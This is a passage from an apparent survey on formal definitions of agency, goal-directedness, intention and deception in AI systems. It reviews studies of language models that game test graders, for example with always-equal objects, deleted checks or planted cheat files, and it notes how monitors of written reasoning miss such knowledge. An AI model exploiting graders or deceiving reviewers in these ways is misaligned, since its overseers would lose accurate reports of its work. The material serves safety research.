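### Terminal edges

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it responds to the ice only because slipping affects its chance of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use "terminal" edges to mark this difference. A mechanism edge $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

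- $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has stopped $W$ from affecting its children.
- $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has stopped $V$ from affecting its children.

The experimenter stops a variable from affecting its children by changing the children's mechanisms so that they ignore their object-level parents. The agent has to be able to learn about this change too.

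The edge from the cheese to the decision rule, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, meets both conditions. It meets the first because $U$ has no children, so there is nothing to cut. It meets the second because, if a coin toss decided where the mouse ended up regardless of which way it tried to go, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved.

The edge from the ice, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$, fails the first condition. If the mouse gets cheese in half of all trials wherever it ends up, the ice no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so its decision rule stops responding to the slip parameter.

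The first condition therefore separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The second tests whether a mechanism adapts because of its variable's effects. If a natural process makes one mechanism vary with another, that dependence will remain after the experimenter cuts those effects, so the edge between the mechanisms is not terminal.

### Recovering decisions and utilities by experiment

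With this definition, Kenton and colleagues can work out a diagram from the results of interventions. The procedure combines two algorithms. The first carries out steps 1 to 3 and the second carries out steps 4 and 5:

1. Take each ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables. Hold all the others fixed, vary the first variable and see whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does for any of the values tried, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
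2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism parent and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism.
3. Test every arrow between mechanisms for the two conditions above, and mark the terminal ones.
4. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Label the rest as chance variables.
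5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms.

The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, so the procedure labels the direction the mouse chooses as a decision, the cheese as its utility and the mouse's position as a chance variable. The procedure finds no agent in a system where $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$ but no mechanism responds to any other.

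A third algorithm does the reverse and turns an influence diagram into a mechanised graph. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under assumptions that include every agent responding optimally to each change of mechanism. They also use it to question earlier diagrams of a content recommender and of an actor-critic system, in which one component advises another.

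In the recommender and the grid of rocks and diamonds, the modeller decided in advance which node was the utility. Here the modeller uses experiments to identify it. This is an improvement if the modeller might guess a system's objective wrongly, as can happen with a trained network. But the result depends on what counts as the system.

### The training process as the agent

For a trained network, Ward and colleagues draw an edge from one mechanism to another if changing the first and retraining the system, with all other mechanisms held fixed, would change the second. If people rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different weights, so there is an edge from the reward mechanism to the policy mechanism.

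This edge does not show that the policy would respond to a new reward after training. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will not adapt, but its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

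Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because most learned policies would pursue something different only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

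In CoinRun, training would presumably have produced a different policy if the researchers had rewarded the agent for staying at the start of the level. The mechanised graph should therefore have an edge from the reward mechanism to the policy mechanism, and the procedure would label the coin reward as the utility. That label fairly describes what training adapts to, but the trained policy ran past the coin when the coin was somewhere else. The node $\tilde D$ represents that policy, but the node and the arrow into it don't identify the goal the policy learned.

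Some frozen systems seem to adapt. Suppose a user tells a language model that a command which used to copy files now deletes them, and the model stops using the command. Its weights haven't changed, but its behaviour now reflects the command's new effect. If we treat the user's message as an ordinary observation, the model's rule for turning messages into actions is the same, so $\tilde D$ hasn't changed and we find no adaptation. But if we treat the command's effect as a mechanism and measure the model's rule separately for each effect, the rule has changed.

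*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a general form of this problem. In its version of the mouse example, the mouse observes which side the cheese is on before it moves. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent if the modeller draws everything as object-level variables, but finds one if the modeller redraws the same system with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism.

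The repeated-trials interpretation is a partial answer because it treats a mechanism as something that stays fixed over a whole run of trials, but leaves the modeller to decide what counts as a run. For a trained network, the obvious choice is the whole training run. For a language model that reads about changes as it works, a single conversation is an equally reasonable choice, and the choice affects whether the frozen model counts as an agent.

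### Are the network's internals the decision, or its behaviour?

Ward and colleagues ask this about a proposal to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to improve human feedback. An interpretability tool describes the network's internal activity to a person, who gives feedback based on both the description and the network's behaviour. In the object-level graph, the internals affect the behaviour and the description, and both of these affect the feedback.

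Ward and colleagues conclude that only the network's internals can be a decision in this set of variables, even though behaviour is what the system does in the world. If the person started to reward something else, retraining would change the network's weights and activations, so there is an edge from the feedback mechanism to the mechanism for the internals. The way the internals produce behaviour would not change, so there is no edge from the feedback mechanism to the mechanism for behaviour.

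The choice of decision node affects the safety analysis. If the internals are the decision, a directed path leads from them through the tool's description to the feedback. The graph then admits an instrumental control incentive on the description, and training could favour networks whose internals mislead the tool. If behaviour is the decision, the description is not downstream of it, so the criterion rules out this incentive, even though training can still shape the internals that the tool examines.

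If the graph leaves out the internals, the mechanism for behaviour covers the whole process from the network's input to its action. Retraining changes that process, so the procedure labels behaviour as the decision. This fits Kenton and colleagues' observation that when a modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels its children as decisions instead. Both graphs can accurately describe the same network, but only the one with internals can help someone decide whether to trust the interpretability tool.

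### Scoring a fixed policy against a goal

To describe what a finished policy pursues, we need a method that takes the policy as given. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that builds on Dennett's intentional stance. A policy scores highly for a utility function if assuming it pursues that function predicts its actions much better than random guessing.

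The prediction needs a model of how an agent with the goal would behave. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that the agent is good at pursuing it. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, they take the policy that reaches that level with the most randomness, or entropy. Such a policy adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the agent's level of success. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these policies, the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

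$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model policy $\pi'$ predicts the action that $\pi$ takes, given what the agent observes. The second is the score for guessing uniformly among the $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ available actions. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and the maximum selects the level of success that gives the best prediction.

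Suppose the mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the utility is $+1$ for getting it and $-1$ for missing it.

1. The mouse's expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The most random policy with this expected utility also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.
2. Using natural logarithms, that policy's average score for predicting the mouse is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$.
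3. Random guessing scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$.
4. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG for getting the cheese.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a policy a negative score, but use the unsigned measure for simplicity.

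A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time. It scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. We would like to draw the same kind of distinction in CoinRun. But if the cheese were always on the right, the mouse would score 0.69 for both goals, and the researchers would have to move the cheese to tell the goals apart.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. They also prove that a policy scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions and the number of actions available at each, because a longer or more complicated task gives more opportunities for evidence of a goal to appear.

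### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know what a policy might be pursuing, we can calculate its score for many utility functions and take the highest. For example, we might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what way. MacDermott and colleagues would choose the preferences as the target variable and consider every utility function over them.

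They tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment, they varied the length of the goal region from one to four squares and computed an optimal policy for each length. The table shows each policy's score for the environment's reward and the average of its best scores among utility functions that a neural network could represent.

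| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one square, the second score is lower than the first because the search for a utility function may not find the best one. As the goal region gets longer, the score for the actual reward mostly falls. The task gets easier, so more policies do well on it, and success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing that goal.

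The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the reward the researchers used to compute that policy. So even if a policy is optimal for its reward, a different goal may describe it better.

Another theorem in the paper helps explain why it is hard to tell whether a policy pursues the reward signal or what the signal measures. If variables $S$ block every path between the decisions and a target $T$, in the sense of d-separation, then the policy's best score over all utility functions on $S$ is at least as high as its best score on $T$. In the grid of rocks and diamonds with no user or parameter tiles, the positions of the objects block every path from the decisions to the reward. Any policy therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards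 those positions as towards the reward. Even if a policy would tamper with the reward program given the chance, we could not tell from its score in this grid.

### What a score leaves open

A high MEG score does not establish that a system would adapt if the world changed. A toy that automatically turns towards the smell of cheese would get the same score as a hungry mouse that behaves the same way. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier behavioural measure of agency. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but they do not count it as an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

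MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the policy encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they choose different first actions and end up in different parts of the environment. They suggest that testing the policy under interventions could help distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, but leave this to future work.

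The score also depends on the choice of target variables. If we include a policy's own actions among them, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. This is why MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to score a language model on the text it outputs. If we leave out something the policy pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

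Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. The computation may also be intractable in large systems, and the paper's experiments covered only small grids.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. All strategies are equally good at obtaining the cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one that is wandering about, and MEG gives both 0. They argue that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues could accept this, since they don't treat a low score as proof that there is no goal.

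Their argument about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour can fit all three descriptions, and we can always make a description more specific by adding a condition. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this and other difficulties that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

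This conclusion is right about the choice of candidate goals, but the comparison between them is not arbitrary, because the variables, the environment and the list of utility functions determine the scores. An experimenter can also separate two candidates by finding a situation where they would lead to different behaviour, such as a maze with a new piece of cheese and a bowl of grain. But a system may have a goal that the experimenter did not think to list.

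Another approach is to examine the network's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse loss functions from those of models trained with dense ones. They treat sparsity as corresponding to goal-directedness. This method doesn't require defining a goal in advance, but it depends on the classifier generalising correctly from the examples they chose. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by applying MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

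### Separating willingness from ability

A policy can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing that goal or because it lacks the ability. MEG allows for different levels of success, but a policy too weak to do better than chance gets a score near 0 whatever it is pursuing. This is a particular problem with language models, whose abilities vary from one task to another.

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a test that treats the two separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as a way to find out how willing an agent is to use its capabilities for a task. The testers first estimate the relevant capabilities in controlled environments. They then compute the best behaviour possible for an agent with those capabilities and compare the agent's actual behaviour with it.

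Suppose two language models have to find the cheapest of ten shops. The first can reliably check the prices at all ten, but checks only three and picks the cheapest of those. It finds the right shop 30% of the time, though it would always find it if it fully used its abilities. The second can check only three shops before it runs out of memory, so it also succeeds 30% of the time, which is the best it can do. The two models would seem equally goal-directed if we looked only at their results, but comparing each with its own best performance shows that only the second is using its abilities fully.

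The comparison depends on how well the testers have measured the abilities. If the first model can check one shop reliably but loses track of the prices after three, the testers will mistake a limited memory for a lack of willingness unless they test its memory too. The testers also choose the goal that the test starts from, so if the first model stops after three shops, they cannot tell from the result whether it is pursuing something else, such as a short answer, or nothing in particular.

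## Intention and deliberate exploitation

An agent may delete a failing test to make the test suite pass, or by accident while clearing out old code. The definition of reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues does not depend on which it was, and a goal-directedness score describes a whole policy rather than one of its effects. Definitions of intention in causal models are meant to distinguish such cases. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been certain anyway.

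### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent whose beliefs are probabilities over causal models and their noise variables, and whose preferences are a utility for each complete outcome. In one of their examples, a person pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The person would have pulled the lever even if that one person had survived, so they did not intend the death.

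A test of one outcome at a time fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. The simple test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore hold several variables fixed together. An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

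- If the variables in the set took the values that the agent's action gives them, some alternative action would be at least as good.
- No smaller set within this one has the same property.

The second condition keeps out side effects. The alternatives come from a reference set, which the modeller chooses.

This definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, but not the values it intends them to take. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the death if the operation fails. To capture this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends to bring about only the best of the values it considers possible.

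### Intentionally causing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition can pick the wrong outcome. In their example, a content recommender shows addictive videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the recommender. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the viewing only in those cases, although it cannot put anyone to sleep. The definition does not count keeping a waking user watching as intended, even though that is why the recommender shows addictive videos.

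The 2024 definition therefore considers outcomes in particular settings, where a setting $\mathbf{e}$ is one assignment of values to all the noise variables. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ a set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $\mathbf{e}$ if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$, and a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$ for each $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$. The setting $\mathbf{e}$ belongs to $\mathbf{w}^O$ for every $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$.
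2. Some policy $\hat\pi$ in $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid \mathbf{W}}}\Big],$$
where $\mathbf{W}$ is the collection of the sets $\mathbf{w}^Y$.
3. The inequality fails if we remove any variables from $\mathbf{Y}$ or any settings from any $\mathbf{w}^Y$.

The right-hand side is what the agent would get from the alternative policy if each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ still took the value $\pi$ would have given it, but only in the settings in $\mathbf{w}^Y$. In all other settings the variable follows its usual function. If the alternative is then at least as good as $\pi$, those outcomes were the agent's reason for choosing $\pi$ over it.

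The expectations are based on the agent's own beliefs about how the world works, which may be false. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's model. The recommender therefore cannot intend the user to fall asleep.

### Two agents and one test file

The following example, with invented numbers, applies the definition to a coding agent. A program fails one check in its test file. The agent has three options:

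- It can leave everything alone, which takes no effort.
- It can repair the program, which takes 4 units of effort and makes all the tests pass.
- It can run a clean-up command, which takes 1 unit. The command tidies the whole repository and deletes the failing check along with other old code, so all the remaining tests pass.

One agent gets a reward of 10 if the tests pass, and the other gets 10 if the repository is tidy. Each agent's utility is its reward minus its effort. The best option for both is the clean-up command, which gives each a utility of 9, so both run it and the file ends up the same.

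To find out what each agent intended, we suppose that one result of the clean-up would happen anyway and calculate what the agent would get by doing nothing.

| Result that is certain anyway | Agent with reward for passing tests | Agent with reward for tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The check is gone | 10 | 0 |
| The tests pass | 10 | 0 |
| The repository is tidy | 0 | 10 |

An entry of at least 9 means the agent would no longer need to run the command. The first agent intentionally made the tests pass, and its deletion of the check was also intentional because it was a means to that end. The second agent intentionally tidied the repository, and deleting the check and making the tests pass were side effects.

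So far the reference set has contained only the policy of leaving everything alone. Using other reference policies changes which outcomes count as intended. The table omits the utility itself.

| Reference set | Agent with reward for passing tests | Agent with reward for tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | Check deleted, tests pass | Repository tidy |
| Repair the program | Low effort | Repository tidy, low effort |
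| Both | Check deleted, tests pass, low effort | Repository tidy |

If the clean-up is compared with repairing the program, the first agent did not intend to delete the check or make the tests pass. A repair would also have made the tests pass, and the clean-up's only advantage was that it took 1 unit of effort instead of 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same effect in a person who takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. They see this flexibility as useful, and suggest that the reference set should contain the actions appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default action and the socially optimal one. A reference set containing only honest work would be a mistake for an auditor looking for deliberate exploits, because it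 hides the intention to pass the tests by whatever means.

No choice among these reference sets makes the second agent's deletion intentional, because neither the deletion nor the pass affects its utility. But the result also depends on the choice of variables. If the modeller uses a single variable for "the clean-up changed the test file", and makes both the pass and the tidiness depend on it, the second agent intends that change. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect in a version of the trolley problem where hitting the one person stops the trolley. The agent intends only the collision if the collision and the death are separate variables, but it also intends the death if one variable represents both.

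Because of the condition on settings, whether an agent acts intentionally can also depend on facts it does not know. Suppose that in 20% of cases the program has no bug and would pass the check anyway, but the first agent cannot tell which cases these are. It still runs the clean-up command, since this gives 9 and leaving everything alone gives an average of 2. If the check were certain to be gone in the other 80% of cases, leaving everything alone would give 10, so the minimal set of settings includes only that 80%. When there is no bug, the agent therefore does not intentionally delete the check under the definition, even though it takes the same action with the same beliefs. It makes sense to say that the agent did not intentionally cause the pass, which would have happened anyway, but less sense to say this of the deletion, which it did cause.

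Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone sets out to do. If the second agent knew that the command would delete the check, it would have indirectly intended the deletion. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent. A designer may still want to know about it, because an agent that knowingly destroys tests while tidying is dangerous even if it gains nothing by destroying them.

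### Intentions and incentives

An instrumental control incentive concerns what every optimal agent could gain by influencing a variable, whereas intention concerns why an agent follows its actual policy, which may not be optimal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, is also sound and complete for intention.

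In a given model, an agent's intentions can differ from the instrumental control incentives in its environment. Suppose the first agent repairs the program instead of running the clean-up command. It gets 6, and compared with leaving everything alone, it intends the tests to pass. It has no intention towards the check, which is still there. But the environment has an instrumental control incentive on the check, because the optimal policy gains by deleting it. The incentive analysis identifies the risk that an agent will delete the check, although this one did not.

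The reverse is also possible. If the repair took only 0.5 units of effort, it would be the best policy, with a utility of 9.5, and there would be no instrumental control incentive on the check. An agent that deleted the check anyway would still intend the deletion, relative to the alternative of leaving everything alone.

That intention disappears if we add the repair to the reference set. The repair is better than the agent's own policy even when we hold nothing fixed, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty and, by the definition, the agent intends nothing. The same happens whenever the reference set contains a policy at least as good as the agent's own, evaluated with the agent's beliefs and utility. Trained models often don't follow the best available policy, so an auditor who puts every alternative in the reference set may find no intentions even in an agent that is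 plainly trying to do something.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

We cannot directly observe a trained model's beliefs and utility function, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They represent the agent as a policy oracle, a map from each intervention on the environment to the policy the agent would then follow. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy, subject to the same minimality conditions as before. The two definitions agree if the oracle is optimal under every intervention and changes policy only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

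An experimenter could delete the failing check from the test file in advance and see whether the agents still run the clean-up command. The agent that gets reward for passing tests would leave the repository alone, for a utility of 10 instead of 9. The other agent would still run the command. The experimenter would not need to know either agent's reward.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun. One agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get it. The researchers did not check every minimal set of outcomes, which they say is infeasible in practice.

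They also tested the language model GPT-4 by changing its prompts:

- A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers count this as evidence that it intended the user to seek help.
- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it stopped. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting, so it did not intend the user to say "apple".
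- When GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first hinted at monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user had said the word. This fits an intention to bring about a means to its goal.

These demonstrations use single exchanges and are not measurements. The researchers treat any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of policy, but small details of a prompt can change a language model's replies.

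Another of their tests shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make an explosive. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it. The experimenter's model of the situation would then have differed from GPT-4's, and the change to the prompt would have corrected GPT-4's beliefs. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognized the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted it from being helpful to being harmless. In that case, they say, the original act may have been intentional.

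It is hard to test whether a model exploits a grader deliberately, because an intervention meant to change one belief can have other effects. For example, adding "the tests already pass" to a prompt also draws attention to the tests, which may make the model think about cheating or suspect that someone is watching. If its reply changes, any of these effects could be the cause. The test works only if the intervention makes the outcome certain without changing what the model wants or its other beliefs.

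*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) deals with some of the uncertainty by allowing a verdict of "not enough evidence". Its method calculates how much agency an agent had in a recorded scenario and a score called the intention quotient. If the agent had too little agency, or its score falls between two thresholds, the method generates similar counterfactual scenarios and averages the results. The averages may still be inconclusive, but that is better than a verdict based on a single scenario.

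### Deceiving another agent

An agent graded by a person may get its reward by giving that person a false belief. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) defines deception using structural causal games. Hammond and colleagues introduced these games as structural causal models with several decision-makers. Each decision and utility node belongs to one agent, and the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model once all the agents have chosen their policies. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

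Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the definition as follows. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false.

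In their example, $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. $S$ knows which and chooses to defend or retreat. $T$ sees only this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if $S$ is weak. $S$ gets 2 if $T$ does not attack, and gets another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. The table compares $S$'s payoffs under this policy and an honest one.

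| Policy of $S$ | When strong | When weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if $T$ were certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If $T$ were certain not to attack, $S$ would do better with the honest policy, so $S$ defends in order to prevent an attack. When $S$ is weak, $T$ acts as though it had seen that $S$ was strong, so $T$ falsely believes that $S$ is strong. $S$ does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed about itself. All three conditions for deception hold, so a weak $S$ deceives $T$.

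The last condition holds because $S$ always defends, so its behaviour shows no belief about its own strength, even though it can see that it is weak. The definition therefore requires only that $S$ lack the belief it gives to $T$, not that $S$ know the truth.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to prevent deception during training. The first, a path-specific objective, removes the influence of $S$'s decision on $T$'s, so $S$ has no reason to mislead. This worked in the game above. In a second game, $S$ could earn reward only by telling $T$ a number, so the same method left $S$ with nothing to learn. The second, shielding, checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible setting and accepts only honest improvements. It found the best honest policy in both games. But checking every setting is feasible only in games this small, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from.

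Deliberately exploiting a grader is not always deception. Under the definition of deception, the target must be an agent, meaning a system that adapts its policy to how its actions affect the world. A fixed test program does not adapt, so an agent that gets it to accept bad code has not deceived it. If the agent gets a human reviewer to approve the code by deleting the check that would have revealed the bug, the reviewer may falsely believe that the code works, and the agent may have deceived them.

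### Whether models exploit graders knowingly

An exploit is deliberate in the everyday sense only if the high reward was the model's reason for acting and the model could tell that the designer wanted something else. A model might submit a trick that passes the tests, believing the trick is a legitimate solution. By the 2024 definition, it intends to pass the tests, but it does not know that it has failed at the task.

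Some experiments record only the act of cheating, not the intention behind it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text-based games and a simulated file system containing planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code and a file with the opponent's instructions. A program recorded each use of these opportunities. Across 12 models and 21 games, the models cheated in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three consecutive games. The averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%.

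A model may open a hidden file while looking around, so reading one does not prove that it intended to cheat. Other results make it less likely that all of the cheating was accidental. Most models cheated more often when the games were harder, as we would expect if they weighed cheating against honest play. Once a model had cheated in a series of *Wordle* games, it almost always cheated again. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the rate but did not eliminate cheating. However, raising the stakes had little effect, and two of the five models in that experiment cheated less when the prompt put more pressure on them to win. If models cheated purely to win, we would expect the added pressure to make them cheat more, if anything.

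Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for knowledge of the exploit in coding models. They trained the models, chiefly the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. A program could also fool these tests in three ways, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The models saw the problem statements but not the tests or the list of weaknesses. They measured real success with a complete set of tests not used in training.

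The pass rate on the training tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they passed the training tests but failed the complete ones.

At each stage of training, the researchers measured whether the model could judge a solution's correctness, predict whether the tests would accept it and explain how to exploit the difference. They used three sources of evidence:

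- **Written reasoning.** Two other language models scored the reasoning the model wrote before each solution.
- **Direct questions.** The researchers showed the model a solution without its original reasoning or test results and asked about it. The same two models scored the answers.
- **Activations.** From the model's internal activity as it was about to answer, the researchers calculated directions that corresponded to high scores for each ability.

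The ability to judge correctness rose first, then the ability to predict the tests, then reasoning about exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Scores on the direct questions predicted later hacking even while the model rarely hacked. Removing the three directions from the model's activations reduced hacking and left its coding ability largely unchanged.

One series of solutions to a sorting task shows why the timing matters. At step 20, the model sorted the list. At step 40, it returned an object that always compares as equal to the right answer, and treated this as correct. At step 80, it was unsure whether the trick counted. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. The exploit was the same at steps 40 and 140, but only the later reasoning indicates that the model knew it had not done the task.

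A model's written output is weak evidence of its reasons. In the GPT-4 experiment with "monkey" and "banana", the prompt had told the model to write its "internal reasoning". Beigi and colleagues found that direct questions drew out more evidence of these abilities than the written reasoning did, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss some of them. But a model that recognises a trick in a finished solution when asked may not have recognised it while writing that solution, just as a programmer can later spot a bug they missed while writing the code.

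The activation results are stronger evidence that these abilities contribute to hacking, because removing the directions changed the model's behaviour. However, these results depend on the direct questions, because the researchers used the scores on the answers to find the directions. The researchers also recorded activations while the model assessed a given solution, not while it wrote its own.

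*U-Space* (2026) has the same limit. It uses 100 pairs of responses to ordinary language tasks, with one response in each pair gaming the stated measure and the other doing the task properly. The cheating ranges from made-up citations to sentences addressed to the judge. Activations in three models distinguished the two kinds of response, including for held-out methods of cheating. The responses came from an existing dataset, so the result shows that the models represent a difference between cheating and honest text, but not that they are aware of cheating when they do it themselves.

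Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training, which is closer to the behavioural test for intention. When they blocked some of the exploits, the models moved to those that still worked. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell, but it returned quickly once they restored the flawed tests. We would expect this if reward was the reason for the exploits. But the models adapted through further training, so the result may describe the training process better than any one trained model. To test a finished model, an experimenter would have to keep its weights fixed, guarantee the passing grade by some means other than cheating, and see whether it still cheats.

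## Goal misgeneralisation as a change in the environment's mechanisms

Goal misgeneralisation also involves a model whose weights stay fixed while something around it changes, but the change usually comes with deployment and may be unplanned. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues changed how the game placed its coins. A mechanised graph represents this as an intervention, made after training, on one of the environment's mechanisms, while the decision's mechanism stays as training left it.

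### Coins and walls

A simplified CoinRun, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Every level has a wall at position $W$ and a coin at position $K$. The agent sees the level and chooses one destination, $D$. The reward $R$ is 1 if $D = K$ and 0 otherwise, which matches the designer's objective. During training, the level generator always puts the coin at the wall. After deployment, it does so in only 10% of levels.

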